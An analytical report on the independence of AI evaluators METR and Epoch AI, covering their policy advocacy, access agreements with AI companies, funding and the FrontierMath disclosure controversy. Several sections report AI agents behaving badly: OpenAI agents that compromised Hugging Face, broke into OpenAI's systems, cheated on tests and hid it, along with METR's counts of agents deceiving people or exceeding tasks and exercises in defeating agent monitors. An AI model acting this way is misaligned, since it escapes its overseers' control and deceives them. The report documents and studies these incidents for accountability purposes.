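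The count alone is data, but when Epoch applies it to a proposed law, Epoch is describing the law's consequences. Epoch adds that the threshold must rise to keep the rule narrow. This comes closer to advocacy but is still a statement of consequences, because it names a change to the law without saying that anyone should make it.

An organization could still favor one side while publishing only conditional statements like these. A legislator can use the number of developers covered to judge how heavy a law's burden would be. Someone worried about dangerous models would also want to know which models would escape the law under a higher threshold, and Epoch could answer that from the same database. If it regularly published the number of developers covered but never the models that would escape, its statements would together make a case for light regulation. Epoch could do this unintentionally,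 because it can count developers but not the accidents a law would prevent.

### What METR has asked for

METR's documents cover the whole scale. The table shows where those most directly relevant to policy fall on it, and its descriptions of the earlier ones are based on METR's own summaries.

| Date | Document | Content | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Response to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency | "Input" on AI accountability policy | Advice to government, of unstated strength |
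| September 2023 | Responsible scaling policies | What the policies contain and why they are promising | Recommending a practice |
| June 2024 | Response to NIST, the US standards agency | Comments on draft guidance for generative AI | Recommending a practice, through government |
| September 2024 | Response to NIST's AI Safety Institute | Suggestions for fuller guidance on testing and safeguards | Recommending a practice, through government |
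| October 2024 | Response to the Bureau of Industry and Security | Suggestions on safety testing and security for a proposed reporting rule | Recommending a rule |
| March 2025 | Response to the White House science office | Four priority actions | Recommending a rule |
| June 2025 | What companies should share about risks | Views on the information outsiders need | Recommending a practice |
| September 2026 | Senate testimony | Account of an incident and a call for disclosure | Reporting data and recommending a practice |

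METR's 2024 responses to NIST are hard to place on the scale. NIST is a government body, but it was drafting voluntary guidance, so METR was in effect recommending practices to companies through the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, was by contrast proposing a binding rule that would have required developers to report on their advanced models and computing clusters.

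METR's most influential recommendation may be that companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which are written commitments to add protections once their models reach a stated level of dangerous ability. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the basic components of such a policy and called the idea promising for reducing catastrophic risks. Chris Painter, who was METR's policy director before he became its president, described these policies as conditional red lines in a talk summarized in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). He also said METR's policy team had a role in setting the thresholds that trigger security measures.

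METR has also advised many of the leading developers on their frameworks. By February 2025 its list of companies with published policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It is hard to say how much of this METR caused, since companies that expected regulation had their own reasons to write some rules before it came.

METR now reviews reports in which companies assess their own risks, so it works within a system of self-regulation that it promoted and helped to design. That gives it some reason to be slow to notice if the system turns out to be of little use. One piece of evidence against such a bias is that in January 2025 METR argued that testing models before their release is "not an adequate framework for AI risk management", even though such tests were among the work it was best known for.

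### The White House submission

METR gave its most detailed advice to government in METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), which it sent to the White House as officials were preparing an AI Action Plan. METR recommended that the government:

- work with AI companies to improve their security and internal controls;
- lead the creation of narrow formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities;
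- prepare to require reporting of large training runs, outside oversight of safety plans, and stronger security;
- measure how far AI is automating research inside AI companies and other critical industries.

The item on reporting, oversight and security is the clearest case of METR recommending a rule, though it is worded cautiously. METR asked the government to "prepare and consider" these requirements "as future circumstances may warrant", and many of its specific proposals begin with "consider". The caution was real for its most intrusive idea, government review of the largest models before development, which METR wrote "may become necessary" if evaluations suggested imminent risk. The caution is less convincing for reporting, which METR did not reserve for an emergency. It described a framework that would require developers to notify the government of training runs above set thresholds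 as a "basic preparation".

That proposal is close to the rule in Epoch's example. METR wanted thresholds that would capture the leading systems and exclude "the vast majority of domestic innovation". Epoch could work out which threshold would achieve that, but only METR said the rule was worth considering.

METR supported these requests with its own measurements. It reported that the time horizon of AI systems had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, systems would handle month-long tasks within another five years. It also reported that AI systems matched the 37th percentile of human experts on its benchmark of AI research tasks. METR would go on measuring the time horizon trend, so if the trend had stalled, METR would have had to publish a result that weakened its own case for the policies.

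The submission also includes weaker evidence. To show that highly capable AI was no longer science fiction, METR quoted forecasts from two executives without naming them, but the footnotes link to the websites of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Both men lead companies that benefit when investors believe powerful AI is close. METR also cited a better source for the same point, a survey in which experts gave at least a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2028.

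Some of METR's language seems chosen to persuade a government that disliked regulation. METR told the White House that none of its proposals needed "entirely new regulatory frameworks", partly because the reporting rule could build on an existing export-control framework. But its summary, also posted separately as *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), lists three things that the government might "require". Companies subject to those requirements would probably notice little difference between a new framework and an extended one.

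METR also wrote that, if the stakes rose, it would be useful to have "neutral third-parties verify claims made within the AI industry". METR is one of the few organizations that could do this, so following the advice would increase demand for its work. It takes no payment from AI companies for risk assessments, so it would gain influence and access more than fees. METR also proposed that the government's AI Safety Institute review companies' risk plans, which makes the advice look less self-serving. Some of its other requests had little to do with catastrophe, such as more frequent surveys by the Census Bureau, which would help people who worry about jobs as much as people who worry about losing control of AI.

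METR's advice since then has mostly concerned information. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR said that companies should track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models and analyze the training data. Two weeks later, METR listed "investigating AI incidents" among the projects that its $71 million in new commitments would fund. The recommendation may well be right, but METR was again recommending work it planned to do.

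### The Senate hearing

Painter kept closer to the evidence at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 than METR had in its White House submission. Painter (2026) opened *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* by saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He then said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

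Even this account went somewhat beyond reporting data. Painter told senators that the hack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued". This claim about the agents' goal is an interpretation of their messages and actions, and a skeptic might describe the same logs differently.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter also urged the federal government and technology companies to tell the public more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. He asked for less than some others at the hearing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, called for new laws and suggested strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired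 the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers.

Several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting. Disclosure is about the mildest thing an evaluator could ask for, and also the one that would most help its own work.

METR's leaders go further when they speak for themselves. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would expect most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilization. Anyone who agrees and thinks the risk is that high has a reason to slow AI development, a step METR itself has not called for. Haggstrom, a Swedish statistician, wrote in *The situation we are in* in 2026 that Barnes had since "stepped up her messaging" with a stark public statement. Haggstrom shares her concern and has shown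 METR's time-horizon graph in more than 20 talks.

Painter, too, has a second role, as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026) introduced him with both titles when he appeared on a technology podcast. When the head of a measurement organization gives an opinion, listeners have little reason to separate it from the organization's views, whatever its formal position.

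### Epoch's government clients and staff opinions

Epoch's advice to governments is harder to place on the scale because part of it is private. Epoch has worked repeatedly with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "to inform their policy decisions", and it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, "especially in government". In 2026 it also advised the EU AI Office. Epoch promises to be open about these partnerships, but it said in 2025 that it could not reveal, for example, "details of upcoming regulation".

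This suggests that Epoch's staff sometimes advise officials on rules that the public has not yet seen. They may only describe the consequences of those rules. But an official in a private meeting is likely to ask an adviser what they would do, and that question is harder to avoid there than in a published report. Outsiders cannot check this advice, though they can check the public part of some projects. For example, Epoch's work on compute trends for the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency produced a short private report for the client and a public release of the data. METR's submissions are more openly political than anything Epoch has published, but anyone can read them and object.

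Epoch's staff are freer than the organization to take positions. Staff and guest writers publish essays under their own names in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*.

METR cited one of those essays, from *Gradient Updates*, in a footnote to its submission to the White House. METR suggested asking AI developers to report how they split their research budgets between compute and staff, because a shift toward compute could be an early sign that AI is automating research. The essay argues that better algorithms probably lead companies to spend more on compute. METR gives only the web address, as it does for its other sources, so a White House official would see Epoch's name and not the writer's. The essay is about economics and recommends no policy, so this is a mild case of a signed opinion being taken for an organization's view. Still, METR used an essay on Epoch's website to support a request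 to government that Epoch itself would not make.

Epoch's defense is that its people disagree too much for an observer to infer an Epoch position from their opinions. Its co-founders' later careers offer some evidence for this. Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, while another co-founder left to start the automation company Mechanize. Hobbhahn testified at the September hearing and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists him only as Apollo's chief executive, so there was little reason to mistake his advice for Epoch's. The risk of confusion is greater with current staff, whose opinions appear alongside Epoch's data.

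### Is choosing what to measure already advocacy?

Some critics would say that a scale starting with "reporting data" starts too late, because Epoch's data has made one kind of regulation easier than another without Epoch recommending either. Officials can only regulate what they can identify, and they tend to worry about what somebody has counted. A legislator can write a compute threshold partly because organizations like Epoch estimate training compute. Nobody publishes a comparable number for how many people an AI system has treated unfairly, so a rule based on that is harder to write.

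METR is a clearer example. In March 2025 it asked the government to lead work on standards for measuring, among other things, AI systems' ability to work alone for long periods and to automate AI research. METR was already measuring both, so it was recommending its own choice of what to measure as a standard for everyone.

The usual reply is that anyone who measures something has to choose what to measure. A national statistics office that publishes the unemployment rate has decided that unemployment matters, but few people would call it a lobby for the unemployed. If choosing a subject made someone an advocate, every researcher would be one, and the word would no longer distinguish Epoch from a campaign group. People can also favor different policies on the same subject. At the September hearing, Hawley saw the Hugging Face attack as a reason for strict liability, while Senator Joni Ernst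 argued that the United States should strengthen its safeguards and keep developing AI, because China would not pause.

The reply answers the claim that measuring is the same as advocating, but it doesn't show that the choice of what to study is neutral. An organization that studies one kind of danger for years will make policies against that danger look more urgent than others, even if every number is right. A fairer test is whether it also studies questions whose answers could disappoint people who share its outlook.

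Epoch does reasonably well on this test. It has studied bottlenecks to AI progress, including whether developers will run out of training data. The answers could support people who expect AI to slow down as easily as those who expect it to speed up. Epoch chooses questions by how much they matter for the future of AI, which leaves out many harms AI causes today. Within that subject, its choices don't obviously serve one side.

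METR does less well, at least in its work on risk. Its Frontier Risk Report could have found the danger of a rogue deployment large or small, but the question came from one particular fear. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived people or both. That count is weak evidence of how common such behavior is, because it does not come with the number of times agents did what they were told. METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating is more informative because it is a rate, though only for those tasks.

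Others have put these findings to political use. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter that draws lessons for policymakers, repeats both figures. In an article on the Hugging Face attack, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted two legal experts who wanted a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents with help from "third-party experts like METR". METR is not responsible for everything people do with its results, but it says it publishes evidence to help the world avoid catastrophe, so it should expect readers to take that evidence as a reason to act.

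## What does METR get from AI companies, and on what terms?

METR gets most of its evidence about the newest AI systems from the companies that build them. On its website, METR lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with the company that built the model. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers, so METR can test one before its release only if the company agrees.

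The companies give METR early access to models, confidential information and large amounts of free model use, but no money. METR publishes general principles for this work, but the terms of a particular assessment are easiest to see in its report.

### How an assessment works

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, together with its earlier one of GPT-5, shows the usual steps.

1. METR signs a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which it promises not to reveal what the company tells it. METR (2026) called the agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol "standard".
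2. The company opens access. OpenAI let METR use the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), which OpenAI normally hides from customers.
3. The company answers questions. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report.
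4. METR runs its tests and may show the company early results. In 2025 it gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 six days before it published its evaluation.
5. The company reviews the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information.
6. METR publishes, with a note at the top that discloses the agreement and the approval.

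Under these terms OpenAI could block or delay the post. Outsiders might not find out if OpenAI refused approval, because METR keeps its work on unreleased models secret.

The right to approve the whole text is also broader than a company needs to protect its secrets, which it could do with a right to strike out particular facts. A right of approval lets its communications staff object to any sentence, including one that contains nothing confidential.

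Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, defended the arrangement after the GPT-5 evaluation. He wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought company review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The items he listed look more like trade secrets than embarrassing information, though only METR and OpenAI can compare the versions before and after the removals.

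Sato's second point is fair, but people may read more into the evaluations than that. OpenAI described METR's work in the system card for GPT-5, a document companies publish with a new model to report its abilities and risks. A buyer or journalist who sees an outside evaluator named there could easily mistake the evaluation for an inspection.

### What METR's staff may say

In February 2026 METR described how it keeps companies' information confidential. It sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

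The policy also covers less obvious leaks. Staff should not put sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting room displays, or bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could then work out which models it can access.

METR staff may use only public information when they talk about AI companies. They can say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one model more capable than another. METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communication. This makes sense because such a remark from someone who has used unreleased models would give the public new information.

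The rule restricts praise of a company as much as criticism, so it does not obviously favor the companies. But it lets them decide when most information becomes public. A METR researcher who knows from an unreleased model that AI hasn't stalled can't correct people outside the industry who believe it has, and can't calm a false alarm either.

The confidentiality levels also cover METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. This may be one reason METR publishes so few donation amounts, though it has not said so.

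Companies also need to trust METR's computer security before they share anything. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an outside auditor checked the design of its security controls. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's internet-facing systems. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believed that nobody had reached sensitive information.

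### How the access has widened

| Date | Work | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | For GPT-4, early versions only | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The model before release and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR removed some details |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's first sabotage risk report | Drafts with and without redactions | METR published its own review |
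| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | Private reports for the companies and one public report |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, and six days on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

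METR's access was poor at the start. In 2024, METR clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the work "informal pilots" and said nobody formally expected it to influence the decision to release a model. METR had tested several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) might have revealed abilities that ordinary testing missed, but METR could not do this.

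By 2025, METR was asking companies for information as well as models. OpenAI answered what METR called an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An evaluator needs to know something about a model's training because a company could have trained it to do badly on certain tests, and the scores alone would then look reassuring. The evaluator still has to take some of the company's answers on trust.

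Anthropic instead writes its own reports on the risks of its models and asks METR to review them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both a redacted and an unredacted draft, which allows a reviewer to judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in the public version.

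The next review exposed a weakness in this method. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report had no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, such as internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions, intentionally or not, by summarizing its evidence instead of publishing it with parts redacted.

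METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. It also published two versions of that review, one of the report as Anthropic first sent it and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original. This stops a company from correcting its report after a bad review and then citing only the review of the corrected text. METR was also free to write that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, although it agreed with the report's conclusion. But the review came out in May, about three months after the report, when Anthropic had already released the model.

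The Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, assessed whether the AI industry as a whole posed a near-term risk of losing control of its systems, rather than assessing a single model around its release date. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had set out a plan to work with AI companies on regular assessments of this kind, and this was the first. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned how the companies used them. The companies also described how their models work and reported incidents to METR in private. They stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, because a company that did so could no longer rely on that reasoning to show what a model was really doing.

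A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to defeat the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

METR used a law firm to negotiate the terms of the Frontier Risk Report. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the results were a private report on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarized the findings across all four. This probably made it easier for the companies to agree, since none of them would face press coverage alone. Some of what METR learned about a company may therefore have gone only to that company.

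Participation was also voluntary. xAI has given METR access and tokens for other work but was not one of the four companies that took part. METR can say much more about companies that give it access than about those that don't, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

Between 2023 and 2026, METR's access improved much more than its right to publish. Its GPT-5.6 Sol post has the same note about OpenAI's approval, word for word, as its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. Between those two publications, METR gained access to internal models at four companies.

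### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had the most detailed published terms of any METR project. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, a day after publishing a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called METR and Redwood "independent testing organizations". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how independent they were in this investigation.

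OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Six of the investigators' seven questions were close to ones in METR's own post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. That question could shift some blame from the model to the test, but it was worth asking because many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake.

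Both sides agreed to leave several other matters out:

- how the behavior arose in training;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

These omissions matter most to readers who want to know whether OpenAI was at fault. The report can explain in detail what the agents did, but it could not have concluded that the company had been careless.

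OpenAI was more generous with data. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, so a planned two days became six. It eventually provided 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked this set by sampling 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing pieces or ended early, so the set captured a bit over 90% of that activity. The check reduces the worry that OpenAI chose only the transcripts it wanted them to see.

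The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have access to both a model and its training data, but these investigators had neither for the main model.

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the project's scope and terms, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report they sent OpenAI had more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is better for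 readers than a right of approval, because the company can protect a secret but can't hide that it removed something important.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many authors show a draft to the people it describes, who often catch mistakes, but changes to emphasis and tone are harder to justify as corrections.

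Safety investigators in other industries have more power than METR had. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes by law, and an airline cannot choose the board's questions or refuse to let it in. METR depended on OpenAI for its invitation, questions and data. Even so, METR published far more than outsiders would otherwise have learned from anyone but OpenAI and Hugging Face.

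### Why free access can work like payment

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts free tokens from AI companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. For comparison, METR wrote in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. According to METR's 2025 fundraising post, some companies also give it free access for research when it isn't evaluating their models.

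The tokens are probably a smaller problem than access to unreleased models. They cost a company less than the list price, and with its new donations METR could presumably buy a good share of what it needs. If METR loses a donor, it can look for another, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A company that ended its cooperation would take away the part of METR's work that donors, journalists and governments value most. In that respect, access could influence an evaluator more strongly than a fee.

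An evaluator worried about losing access could favor the company without falsifying anything, by choosing a milder word, accepting a narrower question, or giving in on a disputed redaction. Each decision would be easy to defend, and readers would never see the alternative.

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and said these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Few organizations would publish such an admission, and it is evidence of METR's honesty. It is also the best available evidence that access affects what METR writes, at least in its tone and in what it chooses to include.

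METR replies that its investigators stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions "even in light of these tradeoffs". The investigators also had an unselfish reason for caution, because the public loses if companies stop inviting them. METR adds that independent donations let it choose its research and help keep that research accurate. This is a reasonable defense, but public-spirited and selfish caution would lead to the same edits, so neither readers nor METR's own staff can easily tell which motive was behind them.

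The companies' conduct since then has been mildly reassuring. After METR criticized Anthropic's February report in May, Anthropic let it review two sections of its August report, and METR published those reviews in October and November. In November, METR's homepage also featured an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. OpenAI let METR test its monitoring system after the Hugging Face report. So neither company punished METR for publishing unwelcome findings. But in the Anthropic case, METR had agreed with the company's main conclusion. It is not known what would happen if METR reported, shortly before a planned release, that a model was too dangerous to release.

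A company that shut METR out would also face questions about why. This protects METR more as it becomes better known, and probably least with a company that has never let it in.

In 2024, METR said that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, and that it did not yet have them. Its contracts have become more elaborate since then, but it still has no general right to test a company's next model.

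### Shares, relatives and job moves

METR summarizes its conflict of interest policy in two sentences on its website and gives the details in a separate, longer document. In the summary, METR says only that it will reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, without mentioning shares, relatives or job moves.

Stock ownership is the simplest of these conflicts to deal with. Former employees of AI companies often own stock in them, and someone with a large holding in Anthropic would gain if a review helped the company. An evaluator can require its staff to sell their shares or keep them off work on that company. Relatives' ties are harder because an employer can't tell a researcher's spouse to sell shares or change jobs. It can only keep the researcher off the project or disclose the tie.

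Job moves are the hardest source of conflict to regulate. METR's founder used to work at AI companies, and its researchers could move to one for much higher pay. A researcher who might apply to OpenAI next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Disclosing shareholdings and relatives at the company would not reveal this conflict if the researcher had neither. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had assessed would help, but it would also make it harder for METR to recruit.

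Unlike a general policy, disclosure in individual reports lets readers see a conflict next to the finding it might have affected. METR's public remarks about its staff's friendships with AI company employees are useful for this reason, but they don't show who on a particular project had which ties.

### Should AI companies pay their evaluators?

Apollo Research, an evaluator that Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn later started, takes the opposite view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says that evaluators should be paid fairly and that it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay the market price. It compares the evaluation business it hopes for with larger, established industries. It presents payment as its policy until better mechanisms become available.

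Apollo has rules to limit the resulting conflicts. It doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. Employees with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside its evaluation contracts with them.

METR would probably have trouble following the last of these rules. Free model access for general research has value outside any particular evaluation, so it looks rather like a grant in kind. Apollo might therefore have to refuse this support, even though it accepts the fee that METR turns down. However, Apollo's rule doesn't mention tokens, and Apollo may not apply the rule to them in this way.

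| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for assessments | None from AI companies | Generally market price |
| Other support from companies | Free access and tokens, including for general research | No grants or investments outside contracts |
| Conflicts among staff | Reduce where possible, disclose the rest | Keep anyone with a financial interest off the evaluation |

There are good arguments for having companies pay METR. If they don't pay for tests of their own products, someone else must, and METR's donors are in effect covering part of the industry's safety costs. Those donors have views too, and many worry about AI catastrophe. A paid evaluator can also grow with the amount of work without having to persuade donors each time. Companies may also take a service more seriously if they pay for it.

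The main argument against payment is that the client chooses the evaluator. Credit-rating agencies earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A rule like Apollo's ban on pay that depends on results would not have prevented this. The agencies' fees did not formally depend on the rating, but issuers could take their next deal to a more generous agency. Financial auditors face similar pressure, but the law requires large public companies to have an audit, and auditors who do it badly risk penalties and lawsuits. AI evaluators have little comparable backing, so a company that dislikes one can often choose another or do without.

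For assessments that the public relies on, METR's approach seems better for now. Fees would not reduce the influence that companies get from controlling access. If a company shut out an evaluator it was paying, the evaluator would lose income as well as access, whereas METR could still pay its staff. Apollo's approach is easier to defend for private testing, where the company wants to find its own faults and nobody else relies on the answer. Apollo's rule on financial interests is also clearer than anything in METR's public summary, but METR could add an equally clear one without taking money from companies.

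Either approach would work better if the law required companies to let evaluators in. If companies also paid into a common fund that someone else distributed, an evaluator could take the industry's money without depending on the company it was testing.

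## How did OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath go undisclosed?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath under a contract that barred Epoch from naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission about six weeks later, just before OpenAI announced its o3 model and promoted it with a record FrontierMath score. Epoch had always been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. It later apologized and made several promises, which it has mostly kept.

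### From the pilot to the apology

FrontierMath started as a small pilot funded by Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software company GitHub. An adviser on the pilot has said that Epoch was then working with problems like those in school olympiads, and that they urged Epoch to use research-level mathematics instead.

Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch has not said how much OpenAI paid. One outsider estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

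In September 2024 Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had just finished a doctorate in mathematics and became the project's lead mathematician. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for roughly $300 to $1,000 each. They signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into online tools such as Overleaf, in case they leaked into the data that companies use to train models. Many contributors concluded that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The precautions protected against accidental leaks, but OpenAI was entitled to the problems and most of the solutions.

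Epoch released its FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024 without mentioning a sponsor. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company but had not yet received an answer. The next three versions of the paper, on the preprint archive arXiv, did not mention a sponsor either. Journalists reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them, and readers had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had a right to see them.

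OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, saying that it had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had managed more than 2%. A few hours earlier, Epoch had posted a fifth version of its paper with a new footnote, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, also thanked OpenAI on X. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work, owned the problems and could read most of the answers, and one reader later pointed out that "support" could have meant many things.

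In January 2025, a contractor on the project, writing as "meemi", posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The contractor said that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, that many contributors had not known, and that Epoch had not told them even after 20 December. Besiroglu replied there that Epoch had made a mistake and should have treated openness with its contributors as a non-negotiable part of any deal with OpenAI.

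TechCrunch covered the story within days, publishing *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) on 19 January. By 24 January, Epoch had posted its clarification, in which it described the main terms of the contract and said it was contacting the mathematicians individually.

OpenAI explained itself less fully. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the company had not yet answered when asked whether it had used its access in training o3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told *Fortune* that OpenAI should explain its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, then wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the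 development of o1 or o3 at all. Nearly everything else outsiders know about the contract comes from Epoch, which described its terms but did not publish it.

### What the contract allowed

| Question | Term, as Epoch described it |
|---|---|
| Who owns the problems? | OpenAI owns all 300, because it commissioned them. |
| Who sees the solutions? | OpenAI sees them all except those of a 50-problem holdout set, for which it gets only the problem statements. |
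| Can other AI companies see the material? | Only if OpenAI gives written permission. |
| Whose models can Epoch test? | Anyone's, and it can publish the results. |
| Could Epoch name OpenAI as the funder? | Only with OpenAI's permission. |
| Could Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was paying? | Yes. |
| Can OpenAI train its models on the problems? | OpenAI promised verbally that it would not. |

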